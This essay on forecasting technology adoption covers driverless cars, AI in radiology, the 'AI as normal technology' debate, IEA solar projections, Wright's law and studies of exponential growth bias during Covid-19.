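Growth has nevertheless been fast since the service began to work. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reported in March 2026 that paid rides had risen from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000, doubling about every six and a half months. In October, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) described an expansion that took about a week. The total is still small, since Uber provides that many rides in about half an hour. Someone who looked only at the total might dismiss driverless taxis, even though the growth rate alone would lead them to expect such taxis to be common within a few years.

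The technology was also much less ready in 2016 than electric motors were in 1899. A car that handles almost every minute of driving correctly makes a good demonstration, but passengers also need it to handle the rare minutes that go wrong, and the British magazine Prospect gives the large number of unusual situations on the road as the reason for the delay. Even proving that a car is safe takes a very long time. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far a fleet would have to drive without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it was safer than human drivers, who caused about 1.09 deaths per hundred million miles:

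$$n=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}.$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years. When the software is updated, it is also unclear whether the old miles still count.

Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, debate whether AI in general faces this kind of delay. Developers have to wait for real-world failures to learn from, and the public may not want to be test subjects. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a similar argument by contrasting driverless cars with AlphaZero, which learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars took more than two decades because each round of improvement had to take place on roads, and safety limited how quickly companies could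 expand the next round. Companies that went faster did badly. Uber sold its driverless unit after a test car killed a pedestrian, and General Motors closed its subsidiary Cruise after California suspended its permit.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which expects very rapid AI progress, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It concludes that the delay came from how much data the software needed, and that future systems may need far less. This is a good argument about learning to drive, but it doesn't help much with RAND's calculation, because developers would still have to show that a car that learned in an afternoon almost never kills anyone.

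### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, said people should "stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, according to Narayanan's slides for a talk based on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*.

Nine years later there were more radiologists, and hospitals were competing to hire them. According to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. By then, American regulators had also cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic used more than 250 AI models in radiology and employed 55% more radiologists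 than in 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Hinton's prediction about AI's capability has held up better than his advice about employment. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 80,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) found that AI support cut the work of reading scans by 44% while finding at least as many cancers. But reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a study in which it took up 36% of radiologists' time, with much of the rest going to patients, other doctors and trainees. Most models detect only one or a few conditions, and many are less accurate in hospitals whose scans they weren't trained on. Insurers and courts also want a person to be responsible for the diagnosis. Cheaper and faster reading encourages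 doctors to order more scans, too.

Some medical AI has failed in use. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually means the doctor already suspected an infection.

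A country that followed Hinton's advice and stopped training radiologists in 2016 would have run short of them in the early 2020s, just as demand was growing, because training takes about five years after medical school. Narayanan observes that the job keeps growing even though nobody has identified an ability in which radiologists beat AI. This may change, and a model that reads every kind of scan would be a greater threat to radiologists' jobs than 250 narrow ones. But AI's abilities have not reduced employment nearly as soon as Hinton expected.

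### Amara's law and how to refute it

The "First Law of Technology" that Francis Collins invoked for genomics says that people overestimate the effects of a new technology in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. It is usually called Amara's law, after Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future in California, though nobody seems to have found a dated text in which Amara first wrote it. In *Libraries of the Future* (1965), the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider wrote very similarly that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten, and he already called this a maxim.

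When a technology's adoption follows an S-curve, a straight-line forecast can be too high at first and too low later, as the history of electricity shows. Someone in 1882 who expected the electric share of factory power to rise by one percentage point a year would have predicted 17% for 1899, when the actual share was less than 5%, and 47% for 1929, when it was nearly 80%.

Testing the law requires forecasts of the same quantity by the same people at two distances, with the start of the long run fixed in advance. If the law holds, the near forecasts will be too high and the distant ones too low. It has some clear counterexamples. Collins's forecast had sequencing costs falling too slowly from the start. The International Atomic Energy Agency greatly overestimated what nuclear capacity would be in 2000, and half a century after that forecast, the world still has only about a tenth of the predicted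 capacity.

People also tend to apply Amara's law to technologies that succeeded. A forecaster who expected a lot from a technology that never took off overestimated its effects in both the short run and the long run. The law therefore gives no reason to think that driverless cars or AI in radiology must eventually exceed expectations after disappointing people, though the recent growth in Waymo's rides makes this more likely for cars.

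### "AI as normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor use this history to argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. They don't mean that its effects will be small, and they compare it to electricity. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Better AI methods affect society only after somebody has turned them into products and people and organizations have changed how they work.
2. Where mistakes are dangerous, safety makes adoption very slow.
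3. Elsewhere, the speed at which people and organizations can change limits adoption.
4. Developers often cannot build a reliable product without learning from real use, so adoption also limits the products.
5. Benchmarks measure methods, so rapid progress on them says little about any of these stages.
6. The economic effects will therefore be gradual even if the methods improve very quickly.

To support the claim that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous, they looked at about fifty uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. To support the claim that organizations adapt slowly, they cite factory electrification and an August 2024 survey, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Their example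 of a misleading benchmark is the bar exam, on which GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10%, even though lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions.

The conclusion is bold because it covers even AI that improves itself. In a guide published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that many of the limits lie outside the AI systems, so better technical design cannot remove them. On this view, arguments over when human-level AI will arrive matter less than people suppose. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

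The AI Futures Project objects mainly to the claims about adoption. It argues that a hospital buying a sepsis tool in the 2010s needed contracts, committees and training, while a doctor can now ask a chatbot about a treatment plan without telling anyone. The group also thinks the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, especially AI companies, which have few regulations or old habits to slow them down. If AI speeds up AI research, slow adoption in industries such as insurance would do little to hold that research back.

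The two sides even disagree about what doctors are doing now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI for something, but only about 12% used it to help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The surveys can't have measured the same thing in the same population, so neither number should carry much weight until someone reconciles them.

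### What the adoption figures support

ChatGPT's user numbers are the most familiar evidence that AI is spreading unusually fast. According to OpenAI, its weekly users rose from about 200 million in August 2024 to 800 million in October 2025. AI as Normal Technology argues that the famous chart of ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months captures only curious early users, and notes that growth then slowed sharply. Growth did slow for the first year or so, but that makes the later quadrupling harder to dismiss as early curiosity.

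The number of people who use ChatGPT is a poor measure of how much they use it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) counted 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025, or about 26 per user. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work. The number of users supports the AI Futures Project's view that AI reaches people quickly, but the number and purpose of the messages fit the view that its economic effects come more slowly.

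The share of working hours is a better measure for this dispute. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reported in November 2025 that generative AI assisted about 5.7% of American working hours that August, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. That share is low, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but it is growing quickly for a measure that depends on people changing their habits.

Firms seem to be adopting AI more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites regular US Census Bureau surveys in which the share of firms reporting recent use of AI in any part of their business rose from 18% to 22% over eight months. This mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since nearly four in five firms still report no recent use, years after ChatGPT's release. But the share grew at a rate of about six percentage points a year, twice the rate at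 which electricity spread through factories in the 1920s. The comparison favors AI, because a firm can answer yes when one employee uses a chatbot, while the electrical figures measure how much of the factories' power had switched to electricity.

Revenue is the best evidence that AI is being adopted unusually fast. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, Sherwood News reported, and The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026. Reuters reported that month, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The AI Futures Project suggests that willingness to pay may be the simplest measure of how much AI matters to its users, and by that measure AI is spreading extremely fast. But the two companies' combined revenue is still only about a tenth of one percent of world output, so it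 does not yet show a transformed economy.

The AI companies also use their own products heavily. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and code is only part of research, but the increase supports the claim that some organizations can reorganize in about a year. The AI Futures Project's argument depends more on these organizations than on the average firm.

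A change at OpenAI in August 2025 also fits badly with the analogy to electric factories. Almost a year after ChatGPT began to offer "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, less than 1% of users tried them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as evidence of slow diffusion, but they also report that use rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to think. Factory owners had to put up new buildings to benefit from unit drive, whereas OpenAI only had to change a default setting. Probably the most important open question in the dispute is how much of the remaining delay could be removed as easily.

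### A dispute about history

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that such disputes are mostly about how to read the history of technology. They divide the participants into transformationalists, who believe AI will profoundly change society, and skeptics, who doubt it will. They trace the disagreement to three questions: whether intelligence is possible outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological growth will accelerate, stay steady or stall. They think technical expertise cannot settle these questions, and some may never have a full answer.

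The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees accelerating growth in the history of technology, while the physicist Theodore Modis sees S-curves that will level off. Both views can fit the same data, because the early part of an S-curve looks like exponential growth.

But evidence can settle parts of the dispute. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and estimated that it would level off at about 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini report that adoption has since reached about 92% in the United States and is still rising. Likewise, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast would look wrong if AI assisted half of all working hours by 2030, and the AI Futures Project's would look wrong if the AI companies automated most of their research and progress did not speed up.

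We can't use history to choose between them in advance. David and Wright thought the dynamo showed that it was too soon to be disappointed with computers, but warned that it didn't show that productivity had to surge, or when it would. The electric motor took forty years to transform American factories, partly because of expensive buildings, local politics and a world war. Few of these have an obvious counterpart in the spread of software.

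## Solar power: projections that stayed too low

Factories were slow to use electric motors well, but for about two decades solar panels spread faster than the leading energy forecasters projected. Those forecasters published new projections every year, so we can measure their errors.

The best-known projections come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy governments. Each autumn it publishes the *World Energy Outlook*, which it has called "the world's most authoritative source of energy-market analysis and projections", according to pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020).

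### Two decades of flat lines

In its 2011 Outlook, the IEA projected that solar panels would generate 740 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2035, up from 20 TWh in 2009, as pv magazine's *EuPD Research* (2011) reported. This meant growth of 15% a year. The world passed 740 TWh around 2020, and in 2025 it got about 2,800 TWh from solar, according to IEA figures in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Generation grew by an average of about 36% a year from 2009 to 2025.

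The error is easier to see in projections of new capacity, measured in gigawatts (GW). The table compares the capacity built worldwide with projections reported by Business Insider (2016), pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), a pv magazine column on the 2022 edition, and TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*.

| Projection | Yearly additions expected | What the world built |
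|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | About 50 GW, levelling off from 2017 | 97 GW in 2017 |
| 2018, central scenario | Steady decline to about 90 GW by 2035 | About 135 GW in 2020, 605 GW in 2025 |
| 2022, net-zero scenario | Growth to a peak of 657 GW in 2040 | 605 GW in 2025 |
| 2025, two scenarios | An average of 540 or about 650 GW to 2035 | Too early to say |

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted this record in a famous chart. A steep curve shows actual installations, and a nearly flat line branches off it for each edition's projection. Green Car Reports' *Soaring growth of solar power demonstrated in one chart* (2017) explained that the IEA raised its starting point every year to match the latest figures but did not project similar growth after that. Hoekstra wrote that every edition since 2002 had assumed the sector "would hardly grow or even contract",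 according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why does the IEA always underestimate solar energy's rapid growth* (2017).

Falling panel costs contributed to nearly all of these misses, so they are not independent. But they reflect worse on the IEA than ten forecasts made on the same day and upset by the same surprise would, because the IEA could see each year that its previous projection had been too low, and it kept publishing new ones with the same shape.

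Other forecasters' projections were also too low. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to reach no more than 120 to 125 GW through 2024, but the industry passed that level in 2020, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. The research firm BloombergNEF expected 124 to 157 GW for 2021, then raised its range to 160 to 209 GW. Even Greenpeace's projections were too low, as Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* shows, so a preference for fossil fuels can't be the whole explanation.

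### The IEA's defence

The IEA replies that people misread its projections. Its *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) says that the Outlook presents several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast". The central scenarios have mostly described what would happen if governments kept to policies they had already adopted or announced. If governments then adopt stronger policies, a different outcome doesn't show that the projection was wrong.

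This defence is reasonable for part of the record. In 2008 China set a target of 1.8 GW of solar capacity by 2020. By the end of 2016 it had raised the target to 105 GW, as the IEA pointed out in a 2019 article, *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*. Nobody could have predicted the second target from the first. The IEA also calculated in the article that the combined policy ambitions of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India would require only about 70 GW of new solar a year.

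But stronger policies can't explain most of the gap, even on the IEA's own numbers. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey compared the scenarios in the 2018 edition. Yearly installations by 2040 were roughly twice as high in a scenario with much more aggressive policies as in the central one. By 2025, the world was building more than six times the central figure, far above even the aggressive scenario.

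The net-zero scenario also weakens the defence, because it works backwards from a climate target and so isn't limited by existing policies. Yet the world came close to the scenario's 2040 peak fifteen years early.

The IEA also publishes real forecasts in a separate series of reports, and those were too low as well. In May 2021, it raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by 25% after only six months (Evans, 2021, *‘Exceptional new normal’*). By December 2022, it expected 76% more growth in renewables than it had two years earlier (Gabbatiss, 2022, *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*). New policies partly explain the second revision, but forecasters are supposed to allow for the chance of new policies.

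Pielke argues in *Hits and Misses* that a scenario must be plausible to be useful in practice. Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* quotes the IEA describing its stated-policies scenario as "the prevailing direction of travel for the energy system". Someone planning a power grid could understandably read that as a forecast.

The defence excuses the IEA for failing to predict Chinese policy, but not for projecting that growth would stop almost immediately. Koomey asks why, if policy had caused the growth, keeping that policy would end it.

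### The absurd number that was nearly right

In its 2019 article, the IEA also calculated the result of continued exponential growth, which it evidently found hard to believe. Yearly installations had been growing at 27% a year. At that rate, they would pass 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030, more than six times the total capacity of power plants of any kind built in 2015.

The same calculation gives about 656 GW for 2025, 8% more than the 605 GW the world built. The exponential was much too high for 2020, but after eight years it was far closer than the flat line.

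The article also made some better arguments. Solar panels produce most of their power around midday, so each new panel is worth less as solar's share of the grid rises. The IEA expected this to make solar less competitive in India after 2030, even if panels kept getting cheaper. The article noted that yearly additions of onshore wind had fallen from 65 GW to 44 GW in two years, even though onshore wind was about 30% cheaper than solar in 2017. That slump ended (the world added 159 GW of wind in 2025, including offshore), but it shows that installations of a cheap technology can fall.

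### Wright's law

A better way to forecast solar starts from cost. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright noticed that aeroplanes became cheaper to build by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. He was studying how manufacturers got better at making a fixed design, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out, though people now apply his law to products whose designs change all the time. The law is

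$$c = c_1x^{-b},$$

where *x* is the number of units ever produced, *c* is the cost of a unit at that point, *c*₁ is the cost of the first unit, and *b* measures how quickly costs fall. Doubling *x* multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then 2⁻ᵇ = 0.8, which makes *b* about 0.322. Ten times the cumulative output then multiplies the cost by

$$10^{-0.322}\approx 0.48,$$

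so a unit costs about 48% of what it did before. A hundred times the output brings the cost down to about 23%.

Koomey estimates that the cost of solar panels has historically fallen by 20% to 25% with each doubling of total capacity, and uses this rate to show that the IEA's projections of flat annual additions were inconsistent. The world had about 400 GW of solar at the end of 2017. Adding 100 GW a year for twenty years would multiply the total by six, to 2,400 GW, which by Wright's law would cut the cost by at least 44%. It would be strange for panels to become that much cheaper over two decades without annual sales rising.

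### How well the law predicts

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy and colleagues tested Wright's law against five other formulas, using cost and production data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy equipment. They fitted each formula to the early part of each technology's record, used it to predict the later part, and compared the errors. Wright's law gave the best predictions. A generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of output, was nearly as accurate.

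There is a mathematical reason why the two performed so similarly. If cumulative production grows exponentially, so that *x* = *x*₀*e*^(*gt*), then Wright's law becomes

$$c=c_1x_0^{-b}e^{-bgt},$$

which is Moore's law with a yearly decline set by *bg*. Nagy and colleagues found that production usually did grow roughly exponentially. François Lafond and colleagues later compared the two laws again in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) and found that Wright's law was only slightly better. When one law predicted too high a cost, the other nearly always did too.

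A good trend forecast should also say how wrong it is likely to be. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked this out in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), using data on 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift, meaning that it moves by the same average amount each year plus a random shock. In the simplest version, a forecast made *τ* years ahead from *m* past yearly changes has an expected squared error of

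$$K^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right),$$

where *K* is the typical size of the yearly shock. The *τ* term comes from shocks that pile up after the forecast. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from having misjudged the trend in the first place, and it dominates when the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back.

A ten-year forecast based on only five yearly changes has a typical error five times as large as a one-year forecast from the same data. Using thirty yearly changes cuts the ten-year error by about a third. A forecaster with a long record can therefore make a useful ten-year forecast by extending the trend, as long as the forecast gives a wide range.

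The models that governments use for climate policy predicted solar costs much less accurately than a simple trend would have. For *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Rupert Way and colleagues gathered 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, costs would have fallen 23% at the average projected rate, but they fell about 80%.

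### Experts against simple formulas

Experts may have made better forecasts than the large models. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested this on six energy technologies. It compared 2019 costs with expert elicitations, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of future costs, and with forecasts that applied Wright's law and Moore's law from various past starting years.

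The formulas predicted the cost better than the experts did, even though the experts knew about research in progress that no formula could take into account. The formulas' ranges contained the actual cost more often, and their medians were closer to it.

But both methods underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Like the invented analyst A described earlier, the experts made middle guesses that were too pessimistic, and like analyst B, they gave ranges that were too narrow. Narrow ranges are common. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that earlier reviews often found experts seriously overconfident about the cost and performance of technologies.

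The six technologies are also weaker evidence than six independent cases would be. Meng and colleagues think that policy and market changes across the energy sector probably caused the shared underestimate. One of them cautioned, in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, that the study covers one period and correlated technologies. This affects the comparison between experts and formulas less, because the same unexpected changes affected both sets of forecasts.

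### Nuclear power, where costs rose

Not every technology gets cheaper with practice, and nuclear power is the standard counterexample. Arnulf Grubler estimated in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010) that the construction cost per unit of capacity more than tripled between the first and last generations of French reactors, even though France had a single state-owned utility and fairly standard designs. Later work with official accounts found a much smaller increase. Costs rose steeply in the United States, and Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020) that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from things other than the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers.

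Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared nuclear construction costs in several countries in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016) and found that they had fallen in South Korea. Rising costs are therefore not inevitable, and the way a country builds its reactors makes a large difference.

Wright's formula can describe rising costs if *b* is negative. If costs triple while cumulative output grows tenfold, *b* is about −0.48 and each doubling of cumulative output raises the cost by about 39%. A forecaster who applied solar's 20% decline to American reactors would have been badly wrong, but extending the reactors' own record would have led them to expect rising costs. Fossil fuels show hardly any trend in cost. Way and colleagues point out that coal, oil and gas cost about as much after inflation as they did 140 years ago.

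The usual explanation for the difference is modularity. A factory makes large numbers of nearly identical solar panels, so its engineers can try an improvement and see the result within months. A reactor is a huge construction project that can take a decade, on a site with its own problems, under rules that may change before it is finished. Meng and colleagues found the same divide in their 2030 forecasts, where the formulas gave lower costs than the experts did for more modular technologies and higher costs for less modular ones.

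The IEA's record fits this too, as the agency expected too much of large, complicated plants and too little of small, mass-produced equipment, rather than being pessimistic about technology in general. A review by Sven Teske, in *IEA World Energy Outlook*, found that from 2000 to 2020 the agency overestimated nuclear power and carbon capture while underestimating renewables. Forecasters in a later tournament were also too optimistic about carbon capture and hydrogen.

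### Why modellers distrusted the trend

Some of their reasons were good. As *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) notes, the economist William Nordhaus showed in 2014 that separating learning from other causes of progress poses a basic statistical problem. If unrelated research makes panels cheaper, and people buy more because they are cheaper, the data will look as if the increase in production had lowered the cost. This problem matters a great deal to a government deciding whether subsidies will make a technology cheap, but less to a forecaster, at least while production grows exponentially, because Wright's law and Moore's law then give nearly the same answer.

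Costs also can't fall forever at the same rate. Gambhir (2021) lists material shortages and physical limits on performance among the things that could stop the decline, and adds that a technology's learning rate may change as it matures. These concerns are sensible, but modellers who don't know when a limit will take effect have little reason to assume it will be next year.

Koomey suspects that some energy models contained arbitrary limits on how much variable power a grid could take. In 1999, he and his colleagues found such limits in the US government's main energy model, and the limits held back wind power even under a high carbon tax. Hoekstra suggests that established industries almost never foresee innovations that grow exponentially. People also tend to underestimate compound growth, and a figure of 2,100 GW a year would have looked like a mistake to most forecasters.

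### When to extend the line

The evidence supports extending a cost trend when the record is long, the product is made in large numbers from small identical units, and the forecast period isn't much longer than the record. Solar panels met these conditions by 2010. Forecasters should still give a wide range and look for a specific reason the trend might end.

Forecasting adoption is riskier than forecasting cost. Wright's law predicts what a panel will cost once the world has made a certain number, but not how many panels people will buy, which depends on grids, interest rates and governments. The trade group SolarPower Europe expects yearly installations to fall in 2026 for the first time in two decades, according to PVTIME's *Global PV Additions Set for First Two-Decade Fall in 2026*. The pseudonymous blogger Cremieux writes in *Predicting Solar* that China connected 54% less solar in the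 first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, when developers had rushed to beat a change in pricing. Cremieux expects about 515 GW of new solar worldwide for the year and reports an IEA forecast of 547 GW. Extending the 27% growth rate from 2017 gives more than 830 GW.

The IEA's projections may therefore look more accurate for a while. Touriño Jacobo's *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IEA forecast 3,600 GW of new solar from 2026 to 2031. Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026) confirms that this covers six years, an average of 600 GW a year, which is almost exactly what the world built in 2025. The IEA is again projecting flat annual additions, and this time it calls the projection a forecast.

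Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland reviewed three decades of Outlooks and predict in their pv magazine column that the market will reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030. They have long argued for an energy system run entirely on renewables, so they may be inclined to project too much growth. Cremieux's rough model falls between the two forecasts, with 780 to 940 GW in 2030 and a one-in-five chance of 600 GW or less. When Cremieux tested a simple trend rule on past years, its error was half the IEA's but still averaged about 21%.

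## Epidemics and compound growth: how people misjudge acceleration

One possible cause of flat projections like the IEA's is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant percentage. Researchers have measured it in the laboratory since the 1970s, and in March 2020 they measured it during a real epidemic. The bias is large and easy to produce, but it is harder to show that it explains what governments did in 2020 or what forecasters get wrong about technology.

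### The arithmetic of doubling

Suppose a country had 500 cases of a disease three days ago and has 1,000 today. Someone who assumes linear growth expects 500 more cases every three days, while someone who assumes exponential growth expects the total to double every three days.

| Days from now | Straight line | Compounding | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 3,500 | 32,000 | 9 |
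| 30 | 6,000 | 1,024,000 | 171 |

If *N*₀ is the number today and *d* is the doubling time, then after *t* days there are

$$N(t)=N_0\,2^{t/d},\qquad d=\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+r)},$$

where *r* is the daily growth rate. Growth of 26% a day gives a doubling time of three days.

After three days the two forecasts are still so close that a slightly noisy count could seem to support either. *Microbial Primer*, a 2026 introduction to epidemic growth, illustrates the danger with an Olympic swimming pool. If one drop of water doubles every ten seconds, the pool overflows in six minutes, but after five minutes it is only about 1.5% full. The primer also points out that exponential growth can be slow. Savings that earn 2% a year take 35 years to double.

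### Pollution, loans and savings

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an invented pollution index that rose from 3 in 1970 to 7, 20, 55 and then 148 in 1974. They asked for the value in 1979, which would be about 22,000 at the same rate of growth. Ninety percent of participants gave less than half the correct figure, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth (Teichman and Zamir, 2022, *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*). Neither a warning about exponential growth nor everyday experience of growth processes improved the answers.

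Wagenaar and Timmers explained in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978) that participants in this task continue the series at a constant growth rate much lower than the true one, rather than in a straight line. If the true series multiplies by *eᵇ* at each step, people behave as though it multiplied by about *e*^(*βb*), with *β* typically below 0.2. The pollution index multiplied by about 2.7 each year. With *β* at 0.2, a participant would continue it at 22% a year and predict roughly 400 for 1979.

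Showing people more of the series doesn't help, as the title of that paper suggests. People do better when they see the inverse of a growing quantity, such as land per person instead of people per square mile. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), the same two researchers considerably reduced the error by presenting quantities that shrink. Even then, only about a quarter of participants who saw numbers gave the mathematically correct continuation.

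People make a similar error in household finance. Someone who borrows $1,000 and repays $100 a month for a year pays an annual rate of about 35%, because they have the full $1,000 only for the first month. The rate looks like 20% because the interest totals $200. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used American surveys from 1977 and 1983 that included a question about interest rates. They found that households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after controlling for many other differences between households.

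This correlation may not be causal, because people who misjudge interest rates may also be bad at other things that affect saving. Later work by the same economists gives better evidence of cause. People who made larger errors paid higher rates on personal loans, and the gap narrowed after the law made lenders disclose the annual rate.

Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, measured how common the bias is outside the laboratory by paying a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers. They estimated that about a third were fully biased, meaning they treated compound interest as simple interest, and that a simple graph did not help them.

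### People do not know they are making the mistake

Someone who knew they were bad at compounding could use a calculator or ask an expert. Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff tested whether people know this. For *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, they gave 96 students at the Claremont Colleges in California 32 questions about growing assets, without calculators. If *r* is the student's answer and *c* the correct one, the payment in dollars was

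$$\max\left\{25-100\left(1-\frac{r}{c}\right)^2,\,0\right\}.$$

An answer that was off by half or more therefore earned nothing. Before the final round, the students said how much they would pay to be told the correct answer, under rules that made it costly to bid more or less than it was worth to them.

Students who worked without help earned $11.33 on average. With the correct answer they would have earned $25, about $13.67 more, but they bid an average of only $5.70 for it. By this measure 86% were overconfident, and the least accurate students tended to be the most overconfident. Students were also willing to pay an average of $4.59 for a spreadsheet, which did not significantly improve their answers. In another experiment, reported in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, paid participants also strongly overestimated their own accuracy.

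Stango and Zinman's result doesn't quite fit this, since their more biased households used financial advice more than others did. Those households may have sought more help than other people but still less than they needed. Levy and Tasoff's students faced abstract puzzles for small sums, and people may recognise their limits sooner when choosing a mortgage.

### Guessing the course of Covid-19

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans, run in the second half of March 2020, when cases in the United States were doubling roughly every three days. In the first, participants estimated the number of cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average they underestimated the growth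 by 45.7%, and conservatives underestimated it more than liberals. A general lack of concern about the disease cannot explain the result, because participants overestimated the earlier case counts.

In the second experiment, half the participants read a three-sentence warning that American cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget the virus spreads faster each day. They gave more accurate curves than the other participants and supported social distancing more. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the warning also contained alarming news that the other group didn't receive.

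The third experiment avoided that problem. Everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number fifteen days later. Half made four guesses along the way, one for every three days. Their final estimates were 2.7 times as high as the other group's, and they were more supportive of distancing and lockdown. Since both groups had the same facts, working through the doublings seems to have increased support for these measures. The effect on support was statistically significant but not overwhelmingly so (*p* = 0.024), and the survey measured people's opinions, not whether they stayed at home.

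People can also support social distancing without understanding exponential growth. In *What Makes Young People Think Positively About Social Distancing*, a study of German students, 39% strongly underestimated the number of cases in an example of such growth. Yet large majorities disapproved of people who broke the distancing rules in most of the scenarios.

### Doubling times work better than growth rates

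In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) showed that the size of the bias depends heavily on wording. They asked 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, about a country with 974 infected people. Some read that cases grew by 26% a day, others that cases doubled every three days. Both describe almost exactly the same growth, to about a million cases after thirty days.

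The median guess was 15,000 for students who saw the growth rate and 256,000 for those who saw the doubling time. Other students estimated how long it would take to reach a million cases, and the median answer in both versions was thirty days, which was exactly right.

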